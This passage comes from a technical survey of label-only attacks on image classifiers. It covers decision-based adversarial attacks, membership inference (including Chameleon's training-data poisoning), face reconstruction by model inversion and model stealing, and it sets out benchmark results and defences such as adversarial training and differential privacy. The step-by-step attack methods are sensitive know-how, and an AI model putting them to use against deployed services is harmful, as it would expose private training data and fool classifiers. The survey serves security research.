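|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |

DPAttack's advantage was largest when few queries were allowed; with 5,000, three of the attacks succeeded on every picture. The pattern was similar for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. DPAttack succeeded on 30.0% of pictures within 50 queries and 92.5% within 1,000, compared with 17.0% and 85.5% for ADBA. But on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, ADBA succeeded on 72.5% of pictures within 500 queries, compared with 68.0% for DPAttack.

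DPAttack's lead was also smaller when the limit applied to Euclidean distance. With a limit of 5 units and 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 63.5% of pictures against ResNet-50, compared with 61.5% for Tangent, a 2021 attack that uses the geometry of the decision boundary. The paper also reports trials on commercial services and against a defence that looks for related queries.

The theory behind DPAttack has weaker support than these results. The attack chooses its starting direction by assuming that a network is most sensitive to the wave patterns that vary most in natural pictures. For the vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was at least 0.81 for brightness and both colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel to which the networks were most sensitive. This starting direction still worked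 well on ResNet-50, so the theory is probably incomplete.

According to one of the theorems, flipping runs matches the gradient's signs at least as well in expectation as flipping fixed blocks, after any number of queries. This seems too strong, because a search that flips only whole runs may get stuck with some signs wrong, while one that can eventually flip single pixels can correct them all. But the measurements support an advantage for flipping runs early in the search, which matters most to an attacker with few queries.

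### Reaching a chosen class

In a targeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes, a random direction may pass through several wrong labels without ever reaching the one the attacker wants. Untargeted attacks mostly avoid this problem because any wrong label will do. Yuan and colleagues built GuidedRay, released in September 2026, to first find a direction that reaches the target label and then try to shorten the distance.

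The attacker needs at least one picture of the target class. GuidedRay alters it at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It then compares the altered picture with the picture to be misclassified and records whether each pixel value is higher or lower in the altered one. These signs give a direction, which GuidedRay tests with a single query. If the classifier returns the target class, GuidedRay runs a binary search and continues with the block-flipping method of RayS. If not, it alters the target picture again and tries another direction.

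On ImageNet, directions from pictures of the target class reached that class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions from unrelated pictures. Trying varied directions also helps, because when one direction fails, slightly different versions of it tend to fail too.

Yuan and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 correctly classified pictures each from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The classifiers were ResNet-50 for the two CIFAR sets and DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, for ImageNet. The largest change was limited to 0.03 for CIFAR and 0.2 for ImageNet. Bounce, an attack from 2024, estimates gradients at the boundary, as HopSkipJump does.

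| Dataset | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| | Bounce | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| | RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | GuidedRay | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| | Bounce | 0.4% | 1.8% | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.4% | 1.4% | 6.5% | 16.6% |
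| | RayS | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| ImageNet | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| | Bounce | 12.8% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 29.0% |
| | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| | RayS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GuidedRay also beat the other two attacks, Tangent and Sign-OPT, at every budget. The ImageNet figures look better than the CIFAR-100 figures at small budgets partly because the ImageNet limit is so loose. It allows a change of 0.2, or about 51 of the 255 steps, which people can easily see.

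On ImageNet, finding a direction remains the main obstacle. Even with 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found one for only 42.0% of pictures, and its final success rate was 40.2%. Having 30 pictures of the target class instead of one raised the success rate at 5,000 queries to 77.4%, so the pictures an attacker already has can matter more than the choice of attack.

The paper also reports that 47.2% of ImageNet directions pass the one-query test, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% that Yuan and colleagues obtained by scanning 200 distances along the same kind of direction. A single query should not succeed more often than such a scan.

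GuidedRay is little better than RayS, which is six years older, at untargeted attacks. With a limit of 0.03 on ImageNet, both succeeded on 67.6% of pictures within 1,000 queries. Within 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% and RayS on 93.4%.

### Searching in a compressed space

The attacks described so far change colour values directly, which can leave visible speckles. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, May 2026) takes a different approach. Its attack, LGC, needs an autoencoder, a pair of networks that the attacker can obtain without using the target classifier. The encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder turns a code back into a picture.

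LGC searches over codes. Decoded pictures are slightly blurred, so it doesn't send them to the classifier as they are. It decodes both the original code z₀ and an altered code z, and adds only the difference to the original picture:

x′ = x + G(z) − G(z₀)

where G is the decoder. Most of the blur cancels out.

To choose the next code, LGC estimates the gradient with the same +1 and −1 weights as HopSkipJump. It then follows a semicircle from the current boundary point to z₀. Every other point on this arc is closer to z₀ than the current point, so any point where the arc crosses the boundary again gives a smaller change to the code. LGC finds the crossing with a binary search along the arc.

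Khine and colleagues used 200 pairs of ImageNet pictures per classifier for their targeted tests. After 10,000 queries, the average Euclidean distances were as follows:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| LGC | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| HopSkipJump | 21.6 | 10.7 |
| CGBA-H | 50.4 | 12.9 |
| CGBA | 77.9 | 13.7 |
| Sign-OPT | 69.6 | 65.0 |

CGBA is a 2023 attack that follows the same kind of semicircle in ordinary pixel space, and CGBA-H is a variant for more sharply curved boundaries. The paper says that LGC reduces the size of the change sixfold, which is true compared with CGBA on ResNet-50, but the reduction compared with HopSkipJump is about 40%.

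LGC does better on measures that aim to reflect what people see. One of these, SSIM, compares the local structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. In the targeted test on ResNet-50, LGC scored 0.960 and HopSkipJump 0.726. The best attack can depend on the measure of similarity: in untargeted attacks on the vision transformer, CGBA made smaller changes than LGC (1.7 units against 3.1), but LGC scored slightly higher on SSIM.

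Khine and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a larger search space. They show that if a code has k numbers, the set of all differences between decoded pictures has at most 2k dimensions. But z₀ is fixed in any one attack, so the attack can only reach a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs, which has at most k dimensions. Cancelling the blur is a more convincing explanation.

The targeted tests may also have used more than labels. If the starting code fails to produce the target class, LGC adjusts it by minimizing a training loss, which normally requires a model's scores and gradients. Khine and colleagues do not specify which model supplies them. If it is the classifier under attack, those runs were not label-only. An attacker could use a substitute model instead, but HopSkipJump does not need one.

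### The effect of adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. This moves the decision boundary away from the training pictures. A related method, TRADES, trains the classifier both to label pictures correctly and to give similar answers for a picture and a slightly altered copy. Both methods change the classifier itself, so the service doesn't need to recognize an attacker.

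They are highly effective against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Yuan and colleagues ran GuidedRay on ResNet-50 models with the same limit of 0.03:

| Training | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| Adversarial training | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| TRADES | 3.1% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

GuidedRay needed 640 queries to reach a 20% success rate against the standard model, but did not come close to that rate in 5,000 queries against either of the two protected models. HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 51.8% to about 1%.

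Untargeted attacks are harder to stop. Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries and a limit of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, DPAttack succeeded on 97.0% of pictures against a standard network and 21.0% against an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the figures were 97.5% and 48.5%. The standard and adversarially trained networks had different architectures, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

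On the protected ImageNet network, ADBA succeeded on 45.0% of pictures and RayS on 44.5%. DPAttack led RayS by 4 points, down from 8 on the standard network, but its lead over ADBA barely changed.

Adversarial training protects against small changes much better than against larger ones that a person might still overlook. Developers had trained this ImageNet network against changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. DPAttack succeeded on 27.0% of pictures with a limit of 0.03, 73.0% at 0.08 and 86.5% at 0.10.

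LGC's average distance for targeted attacks rose from 6.3 units on the standard vision transformer to 17.1 on an adversarially trained one. For untargeted attacks, the average rose only from 3.1 to 3.3, and the median fell from 2.9 to 1.7. These were two separate models, and the adversarially trained one may already have been less confident in classifying some pictures. Still, the results give little reason to expect that adversarial training will prevent every kind of label-only attack.

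### How much the benchmarks can show

Two hundred pictures are enough to detect a large difference between attacks. At 50 queries, DPAttack's lead over ADBA on ResNet-50 was 32.5 percentage points, far too large to be due to chance. A lead of three or four points on 200 pictures is weak evidence, even though running both attacks on the same pictures makes the comparison somewhat more precise. With 200 pictures, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 pictures. Even if an attack succeeds on all 200 pictures, its true failure rate could be 1.5%.

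The results for HopSkipJump, one of DPAttack's competitors, show this noise. It succeeded on 20.0% of the ResNet-50 pictures with 300 queries but only 16.5% with 400. Extra queries can't undo a success, so the drop must come from differences between the runs, such as their random starting points.

Query counts can also mislead, because researchers usually average them over successful attempts only, so an attack that fails on every difficult picture will look fast. With a budget of 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, one version of Bounce had a median of 8 queries, compared with 36 for DPAttack. But that version succeeded on only 22.0% of pictures, compared with 97.5% for DPAttack.

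Mahmood and Rathbun warn that success rates from different papers are comparable only if the attackers worked under the same conditions. For example, with 1,000 queries against DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, RayS had a success rate of 67.6% in tests by Yuan and colleagues, who allowed changes of up to 0.03, and 86.5% in tests by Liu and colleagues, who allowed up to 0.05. Differing conditions also make it impossible to name the best attack of 2026. GuidedRay is strongest in targeted attacks, DPAttack is untargeted, and LGC is designed to make changes that are hard to see. None of the three papers compares its attack with either of the others.

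The largest uncertainty is whether a real service behaves like the classifier in the test, and testing more pictures would not remove it. In these benchmarks, the classifier usually receives the exact pixel values that the attack computed and always returns the label it predicted. A real service may first resize or compress each picture, which can erase a change far smaller than one step in an image file's pixel values. It may also charge for queries or close the account long before the attack has made five thousand of them.

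## Laboratory tests: learning about the training data from labels

The searches that produce adversarial examples can also show which records a classifier was trained on. Training adjusts a network until it labels its training records correctly and with high confidence, which tends to move the decision boundary away from them. A training photograph therefore usually keeps its label under more noise, rotation or deliberate alteration than a similar photograph outside the training data. Label-only membership inference measures this resistance to change.

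### Measuring how well a label survives

The simplest attack, known as the gap attack, sends the record once and calls it a member if the classifier labels it correctly. On a test set that is half members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

The gap attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the classifier labels it correctly, so it cannot distinguish a member from a non-member when the classifier labels both correctly. If a classifier is right about 100% of its training records and 60% of new ones, the attack is right 70% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

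Choquette-Choo and colleagues built three attacks that use only labels to infer whether a record was in the training data. The first rotates a picture or shifts it by a few pixels and counts how many versions keep the right label. It takes three queries for rotations, or 4d + 1 for shifts of d pixels. The second adds random noise many times and counts in the same way. The third runs HopSkipJump to find the nearest adversarial example and uses the distance to it as the distance to the boundary. All three need a cut-off between members and non-members of the training data. The attacker chooses it using a "shadow model", a classifier that the attacker trains on similar data and whose members are therefore known.

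On CIFAR-100, the boundary-distance attack was 88.0% accurate, about the same as an attack that used every confidence score (88.1%). Combining distances with shifts gave 89.2%. But the gap attack reached 83.5% with one query per record, so most of the success came from the classifier's severe overfitting, meaning that it did much better on its training data than on new data. On MNIST, where the classifier overfitted little, the gap attack was 53.2% accurate and the boundary-distance attack 57.8%.

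The boundary-distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match an attacker with full access. That many queries would have cost about 25 cents at one commercial service's prices. With fewer than 300 queries, an attack using random noise worked better.

Reducing overfitting does not always protect against these attacks. Training on shifted copies of each picture is a standard way to make a classifier generalize, but the classifier also learns to recognize those copies. In one test, this training raised accuracy on new pictures from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the attacks based on scores and distance, but it strengthened the attack that shifts pictures.

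Zheng Li and Yang Zhang independently reached similar conclusions in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*. Their boundary attack needs no data similar to the training data, because the attacker sets the cut-off distance using images of random noise, which cannot be members. On their most overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier, members were on average 1.08 units from the nearest adversarial example, and non-members were 0.11 units away. They scored the attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC reached 0.82 after only 131 queries and stopped improving at about 2,500.

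Their second attack, the transfer attack, tests a record without sending it to the classifier. The attacker sends similar pictures instead, trains a copy on the labels the classifier returns, and checks how well the copy predicts the record's true label. The copy tends to do better on records from the original's training data, even though it was not trained on them. On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack had an AUC of 0.94, against 0.815 for the gap attack.

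### Few confident identifications

Both papers reported averages over sets that were half members. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Chameleon*, asked how many members the boundary-distance attack finds when the attacker can afford few false alarms:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 51.3% | 1.1% | 0.04% |
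| CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 3.6% | 0.02% |

Random guessing finds 1% of members at the first false-positive level and 0.1% at the second. The attack did worse than guessing at the stricter level, even on CIFAR-100, where it was right four times out of five overall. More queries would not have helped, because Chaudhari and colleagues gave it distances calculated with full access to the model. A leading attack that uses confidence scores found 16.2% of CIFAR-10 members at a 1% false-positive rate.

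The attack fails because it applies one cut-off to every record. A clear side view of a red car lies far from the boundary whether or not the classifier trained on it, while a blurred car half hidden by a tree may lie close to the boundary even if it is a member. The records farthest from the boundary therefore include both members and easy pictures that are not members, and raising the cut-off does not remove the latter.

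In later attacks, the attacker estimates how well a classifier would perform on each record if it had not been trained on that record, then checks whether the real classifier performs better.

### Poisoning the training data

Chameleon makes the two cases easier to tell apart by tampering with the training data. Its attacker can add a few records to the training set before training begins, which is plausible when a company collects data from the public web or volunteers. For each record of interest, the attacker adds copies with a wrong label. The classifier should then label the record correctly if it also trained on the genuine record, and incorrectly otherwise.

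The attacker has to add the right number of mislabelled copies of each record. Earlier work used a fixed number, and eight copies per record raised the share of members found by the score-based attack from 16.2% to 91.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. When Chaudhari and colleagues combined fixed poisoning with the label-only boundary attack, that share fell to zero. Too many mislabelled copies outweigh the genuine record, so the classifier gives the wrong label whether or not the record was in the training data. An attacker who sees scores can still tell the two cases apart by how wrong the classifier is, but one who sees only labels cannot.

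A simplified model in the paper shows the effect. It ignores all other training data and assumes that training picks a label at random, favouring labels that fit more of the copies it has seen. With C classes and k wrong copies, the probability that the classifier returns the correct label is

e^(−k/τ) / [e^(−m/τ) + e^(−k/τ) + (C − 2)·e^(−(k+m)/τ)]

where m is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member, and τ sets how much randomness there is in training. Suppose the attacker calls a record a member whenever the label is correct. With ten classes and τ = 0.2, the formula gives:

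| Wrong copies | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 10% |
| 1 | 49% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.005% |

One wrong copy removes nearly all the false alarms and still leaves half of the members. A second copy hides almost everyone.

Real records differ in how many mislabelled copies they need, so Chameleon calculates the number for each one. The attacker trains eight shadow models without the record and adds mislabelled copies until the models' average confidence in the true label drops below 15%. Once the company has trained its classifier, the attacker sends it 64 slightly altered versions of the record and counts the wrong labels. The attacker chooses versions that shadow models respond to much as they do to the record itself.

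At 1% false positives, Chameleon found 11.4% of members on GTSRB, 22.8% on CIFAR-10 and 52.5% on CIFAR-100. It needed an average of 3.5, 1.4 and 0.6 mislabelled copies per record, respectively, and the classifier's test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With the best fixed number of copies, the attack found only 8.1% of members on CIFAR-10. Chameleon did much better than the boundary attack, but an attacker who can poison the training data has far more influence than one who can only send queries. Chaudhari and colleagues left open whether a label-only attack could do well at low false-positive rates without poisoning.

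### From thousands of queries to one

Two attacks published in 2024 query the classifier only once, and all the work is in preparing that query. In both, the attacker builds an altered version of the record that classifiers should label correctly only if they trained on the original.

*You Only Query Once* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that adding a record to a training set moves the decision boundary slightly outwards around it. A point between the old boundary and the new one gets the correct label only from classifiers trained on the record. To find such a point, the attack (YOQO) trains 16 pairs of shadow models, one in each pair with the record and one without. It then alters the picture being tested until the models trained with the record label it correctly and the others don't. A version that needs less computation trains only the models without the record and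 keeps the altered picture close to the original.

On a small CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 2,500 pictures, YOQO was 81.7% accurate and the version that needs less computation was 79.2% accurate. The boundary attack reached 81.4% with more than 20,000 queries per record, and the gap attack reached 67.9%. YOQO's advantage was clearer among the tenth of records farthest from the boundary, where it was 61.2% accurate and the boundary attack 54.1%.

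Wu and colleagues did not report the share of members found at a low false-positive rate. They argue that the measure does not apply because a single label has no cut-off to adjust. That seems too strong, since their own tests varied the weight that YOQO gives to fooling models trained without the record, and a higher weight produced fewer false alarms but more missed members. An attacker could use this weight as a cut-off, although the tests do not show how low the false-positive rate would go.

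*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) trains one set of models to generate an adversarial example and a second set, as a control, to decide when to stop. The attack strengthens the alteration in small steps until the second set's confidence in the correct label falls below a threshold, often 1% or less. It then sends the altered picture to the real classifier. The alteration should fool any classifier that was not trained on the picture, so if the label is still correct, the attacker calls the picture a member of the training data. Lowering the threshold makes the test harder to pass. Without the second set, and with the same limit on the alteration for every picture, the attack found 2.3% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 1.4%, little better than chance.

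Single-query attacks leave a defender with no sequence of related queries to notice, which matters for any defence that learns from a client's behaviour.

DHAttack goes back to measuring distance, but in only one direction. In *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) blend each picture step by step into a plain white image and record where the label changes. They do the same on shadow models that never saw the picture, which gives a bell curve of the distances expected for a non-member. Suppose the label changes after 8 steps on average on the shadow models, with a standard deviation of 2, and after 13 steps on the real classifier. That is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, farther than about 99.4% of the distances expected for a non-member. The direction need not lead to the nearest part of the boundary, as long as it is the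 same every time.

The measurement takes 5 to 30 queries per record. Before that, the attacker sends the real classifier about 20,000 ordinary pictures and trains the shadow models on the labels it returns. Li and colleagues point out that these queries could look like normal use.

The LoMime attack, by Oksuz and colleagues, moves every query into the preparation. It measures boundary distances on a copy of the classifier. To build the copy, the attacker starts with a small set of real records, about a tenth the size of the training set, and repeatedly alters them to create new ones. At each round it sends those that the current copy is least sure about. For a classifier of Texas hospital records, membership inference on the copy was 52.9% accurate after 10,000 queries, 70.9% after 100,000 and 76.6% after a million, compared with 81.0% when the attack had unlimited access to the original.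 The shortfall persisted at low false-positive rates. (The paper's written rule assigns membership to records *close* to the boundary, the reverse of every other attack here. This is probably a slip, since the reported accuracies are well above chance.)

The older noise attack needs 10,000 queries per record, so a million queries would test only 100 records. LoMime therefore takes fewer queries than the older attack when the attacker has a long list of people to test, and more when there is a single target.

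| Attack | Queries per record | Queries in advance | Members found at low false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | about 2,500 | none | 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 3.6% on CIFAR-100, at 1% |
| Chameleon (with poisoning) | 64 | none | 22.8% on CIFAR-10 and 52.5% on CIFAR-100, at 1% |
| YOQO | 1 | none | not reported |
| OSLO | 1 | none | 7.8% on CIFAR-10 at 0.9%; 18.9% on CIFAR-100 at 1% |
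| DHAttack | 5–30 | about 20,000 | in the best case, over ten times as many as earlier attacks, at 0.1% |
| LoMime | 0 | 1,000 to 1 million | shown only as curves |

OSLO reliably finds some members without poisoning, which Chameleon had left as an open question. Peng and colleagues report that it found 6.7% of CIFAR-100 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Figures at this strictest level are less certain than they look, because the test used 1,000 non-members and the rate therefore represents a single false alarm. For Chameleon, Chaudhari and colleagues used 500 records on each of 64 classifiers, which gave them 16,000 non-member tests.

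### Training with differential privacy

Since defences such as MemGuard leave the labels alone, the alternative is to train a classifier that depends less on any one record. Differential privacy makes this precise. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

P(the first dataset gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(the second gives a model in S) + δ

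The smaller ε is, the less one record can affect the trained model. Differential privacy limits every membership attack, including future ones, because the share of members found cannot exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can find at most about 2.7% of members. With ε = 4 the limit is 55%, and above 4.6 this formula gives no limit at that false-positive rate.

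The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how the network learns. In ordinary training, each record pulls the weights in a direction that would reduce the error on that record. DP-SGD shortens any pull above a fixed length and adds random noise to the total. Chaudhari and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers this way and attacked them with Chameleon:

| ε | Test accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
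|---|---|---|---|
| no privacy | 84.3% | 22.6% | 42.9% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 6.1% | 26.7% |
| 50 | 56.8% | 0.0% | 21.1% |
| 8 | 54.8% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 49.4% | 0.0% | 11.1% |

At ε = 4, the attack is barely better than guessing, but the classifier also gets half of its answers wrong. The zeros in the third column slightly exaggerate the protection. Guessing at random would find 1%, so a zero probably means that so many non-members tied for the most member-like score that the attack could not flag only a few of them.

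Most of the accuracy disappears between training without privacy and training at ε = 100, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Part of that loss may come from two other changes Chaudhari and colleagues made. They dropped the shifted and flipped copies of pictures, as is common in private training, and replaced one type of layer in the network.

Oksuz and colleagues found a much smaller loss of accuracy on a small dataset of places that people had visited. With ε = 20, the accuracy of a direct attack fell from 88.7% to 73.7%, while the classifier's own accuracy fell from 60.8% to 60.0%. Attacking through a copy worked about as well as attacking directly. A simpler method, L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, cut the direct attack's accuracy to 81.7%. It also raised the classifier's accuracy to 66.6%, because the undefended classifier had overfitted heavily.

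Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that DP-SGD and strong L2 regularization were the only defences that consistently worked, even for unusual records, which are the easiest to identify. But to keep their CIFAR-10 classifier as accurate as an undefended one, they had to let ε rise above 100. The best compromise was to train a network on public pictures first and then apply DP-SGD only while adapting it to the private ones. This stopped most of the leakage with little loss of accuracy, but it requires public data similar enough to the private data to be useful.

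Adversarial training protects well against targeted misclassification but may make membership easier to infer. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, OSLO at first wrongly flagged more than half of the non-members, because an alteration strong enough to fool ordinary models did not fool this one. After Peng and colleagues adversarially trained their own models too, OSLO found 15.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.7%, compared with 7.8% at 0.9% on the undefended classifier.

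### Is membership inference a serious threat?

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that these attacks do little harm and that companies defending against them risk weakening their models for little benefit. The review covers attacks that use scores as well as those that use labels. It counts an attack as a real threat only if it works on a classifier that does not overfit and is accurate enough to deploy, if its positive answers are almost always right, if it takes a practical amount of computation, and if membership would reveal something sensitive.

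Many of the label-only results fail the first two tests. Jebreel and colleagues allow a gap of up to ten percentage points between training and test accuracy. Oksuz and colleagues attacked classifiers that were right about nearly all of their training records but only 54% to 66% of new ones. Wu and colleagues trained every network to at least 98% accuracy on its training set, often with just 2,500 pictures, and found that all the attacks weakened as the training set grew. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that OSLO and Chameleon attacked were 83% and 84% accurate, whereas the best classifiers exceed 99%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did test a better model, a CIFAR-10 network with 96% accuracy, and their attacks still matched a score-based attack, but they reported only the attacks' average accuracy.

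The review also objects to test sets that are half members. In practice, most of the people an attacker might ask about will not be in the training data. If a fraction p of them are, the share of positive answers that are right is

p·TPR / [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR]

where TPR is the share of members found and FPR the share of non-members wrongly flagged. Jebreel and colleagues suggest p = 10% and ask for 95% of positive answers to be right. Their formula changes the published results as follows:

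| Attack | Members found | False positives | Right if half are members | Right if 10% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance, CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 1% | 78% | 29% |
| OSLO, CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 96% | 74% |
| OSLO, CIFAR-100 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 99% | 88% |
| Chameleon, CIFAR-100 | 29.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% |

Only Chameleon passes, and its attacker had to poison the training data.

The other two tests are more debatable. The review rates any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally demanding, which would include YOQO, Chameleon and OSLO, which trains 6 to 18 models. But Chameleon's full set of 80 shadow models took under two hours to train on one consumer graphics card. Training the extra models would be impractical only where the original classifier took a very large amount of computation to train.

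On sensitivity, Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker can be certain of someone's private attribute only if the training data cover the whole population. Otherwise, the record might belong to another person with the same known details. But if the data cover everyone, membership is already known. The argument is convincing for an attacker who hopes to learn a salary from a general survey. It is less convincing for a classifier trained only on cancer patients, where membership reveals the diagnosis. An attacker who holds a detailed medical record may have little doubt about whose it is, and an insurer or employer could act on a strong suspicion without proof.

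These attackers also tend to know a lot already. The attacker in OSLO had 25,000 pictures from the same source as the training data, as many as the developer had used. The attacker in DHAttack normally knows the network's architecture as well. Data from the same source are easy to obtain for CIFAR-10 but much harder to obtain for hospital records. The laboratory results show that hiding scores does not prevent overfitted classifiers from leaking membership, but they are much weaker evidence that a label-only attacker could identify individuals in the training data of a well-made commercial classifier.

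### Reconstructing a face from a name

A membership attacker already has the record, while a model inversion attacker may start with only a person's name.

Searching over pixels would be hopeless, since almost every combination of pixels looks like noise. Attackers therefore use a generator, a network trained on public photographs of other people that turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into a realistic face. Changing the code slightly changes the face slightly. The attack that Kahla and colleagues introduced in 2022, known as BREP-MI, searches these codes using only labels:

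1. Generate random faces until the classifier labels one with the target's name.
2. Choose random directions and query the faces whose codes lie on a sphere around the current code.
3. If some of them come back with other names, move the code away from those directions and try again.
4. If they all come back with the target's name, save the code, enlarge the sphere and repeat.

The search ends when it can no longer find room for a larger sphere. The last saved code lies deep inside the target's region, where the most typical faces should be.

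Each move uses an average much like HopSkipJump's. With N directions u₁ to u_N and a sphere of radius R, the attack moves the code z along

(1/N) · [φ(z + Ru₁)u₁ + … + φ(z + Ru_N)u_N]

where φ is 0 if the classifier returns the target's name and −1 if it returns another. Suppose the code has two numbers and the attacker tries one step right, left, up and down. If only the step to the left, (−1, 0), produces another person's name, the average is (0.25, 0), which points right. Unlike HopSkipJump, BREP-MI uses this information to get away from the boundary.

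The first step can be slow in a system with many people, because the classifier may rarely give a random face the target's name. Once the attacker has found a starting point, each further move requires querying a sphere of faces that resemble one another.

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) introduced a different attack, LOKT, in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*. The attacker first trains a generator to produce faces for a requested name. The real classifier labels the generated faces, and the generator learns from these labels which features go with which name. The attacker then uses the faces and labels to train copies of the classifier. Since the attacker has full access to the copies, they can run an existing inversion attack that needs a model's weights on them. This assumes that if a copy rates a face as highly typical of a person, the original will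 usually rate it as typical too.

The standard test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The target classifier recognizes 1,000 people, and the generator learns from photographs of others in the same collection. A separate classifier then judges whether each reconstruction shows the right person. The approximate success rates for three target networks were:

| Target network | BREP-MI | LOKT |
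|---|---|---|
| FaceNet64 | 74% | 94% |
| IR152 | 71% | 92% |
| VGG16 | 57% | 87% |

Hiding the scores does not prevent inversion in this setting. But the public and private photographs are similar in style, cropping and kind of subject, which helps the generator. Success rates fall when the public faces come from a different collection.

Dayong Ye, who later led the work on the meta-reinforcement learning defence, had studied this problem from the attacker's side. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022), Ye and colleagues recovered approximate scores from labels and then inverted those. The method relies on the link between distance and noise. If the boundary is flat and random noise with standard deviation σ changes the label in a fraction q of tries, the distance to the boundary is

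−σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Noise with σ = 0.1 that changes the label 16% of the time therefore implies a distance of about 0.1. Ye and colleagues turned such distances into substitute confidence scores and trained a second network to convert scores back into pictures.

*Unstoppable Attack* (Rongke Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later design that needs no search. The attacker has the classifier label a set of public pictures, then trains a diffusion model on them to produce pictures for a given label. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in stages. Once the model is trained, the attacker can request the target's label and generate as many candidates as they like.

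A few false labels from the defender could push BREP-MI's search in the wrong direction, because it depends on the labels around one face at a time. An occasional false label is likely to do much less damage to LOKT and the diffusion attack, which learn from labels spread across many faces.

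## Laboratory tests: copying a model by training on its labels

LoMime and LOKT train a copy of the classifier as a step towards another attack, whereas in model stealing the copy is the goal. The attacker trains the copy, called a substitute, on collected or generated inputs that the target classifier has labelled. Unlike the attacks on ReLU networks, this method does not recover the target's weights, but it works on classifiers of any design and usually takes thousands or millions of queries instead of billions.

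### Accuracy and agreement

An attacker who wants to sell a rival service needs a substitute model that gives correct answers, while one preparing adversarial examples needs it to give the same answers as the target, including the wrong ones.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, show how far these two goals can diverge. One of their targets, a ResNet-34, correctly labelled 93.61% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Their best substitute for it was 96.67% accurate, better than the original, but agreed with it on only 93.50% of the pictures. Their percentages give this breakdown:

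| Target's label | Pictures | Substitute agrees | Substitute disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,361 | 9,215 | 146 |
| Wrong | 639 | 135 | 504 (452 of them correct) |

The substitute reproduced 98% of the target's correct labels but only 21% of its mistakes. It was more accurate than the target, probably because its training started from a network already trained on ImageNet and because the attacker's 45,000 pictures came from the target's own training set, where a well-trained network makes few mistakes.

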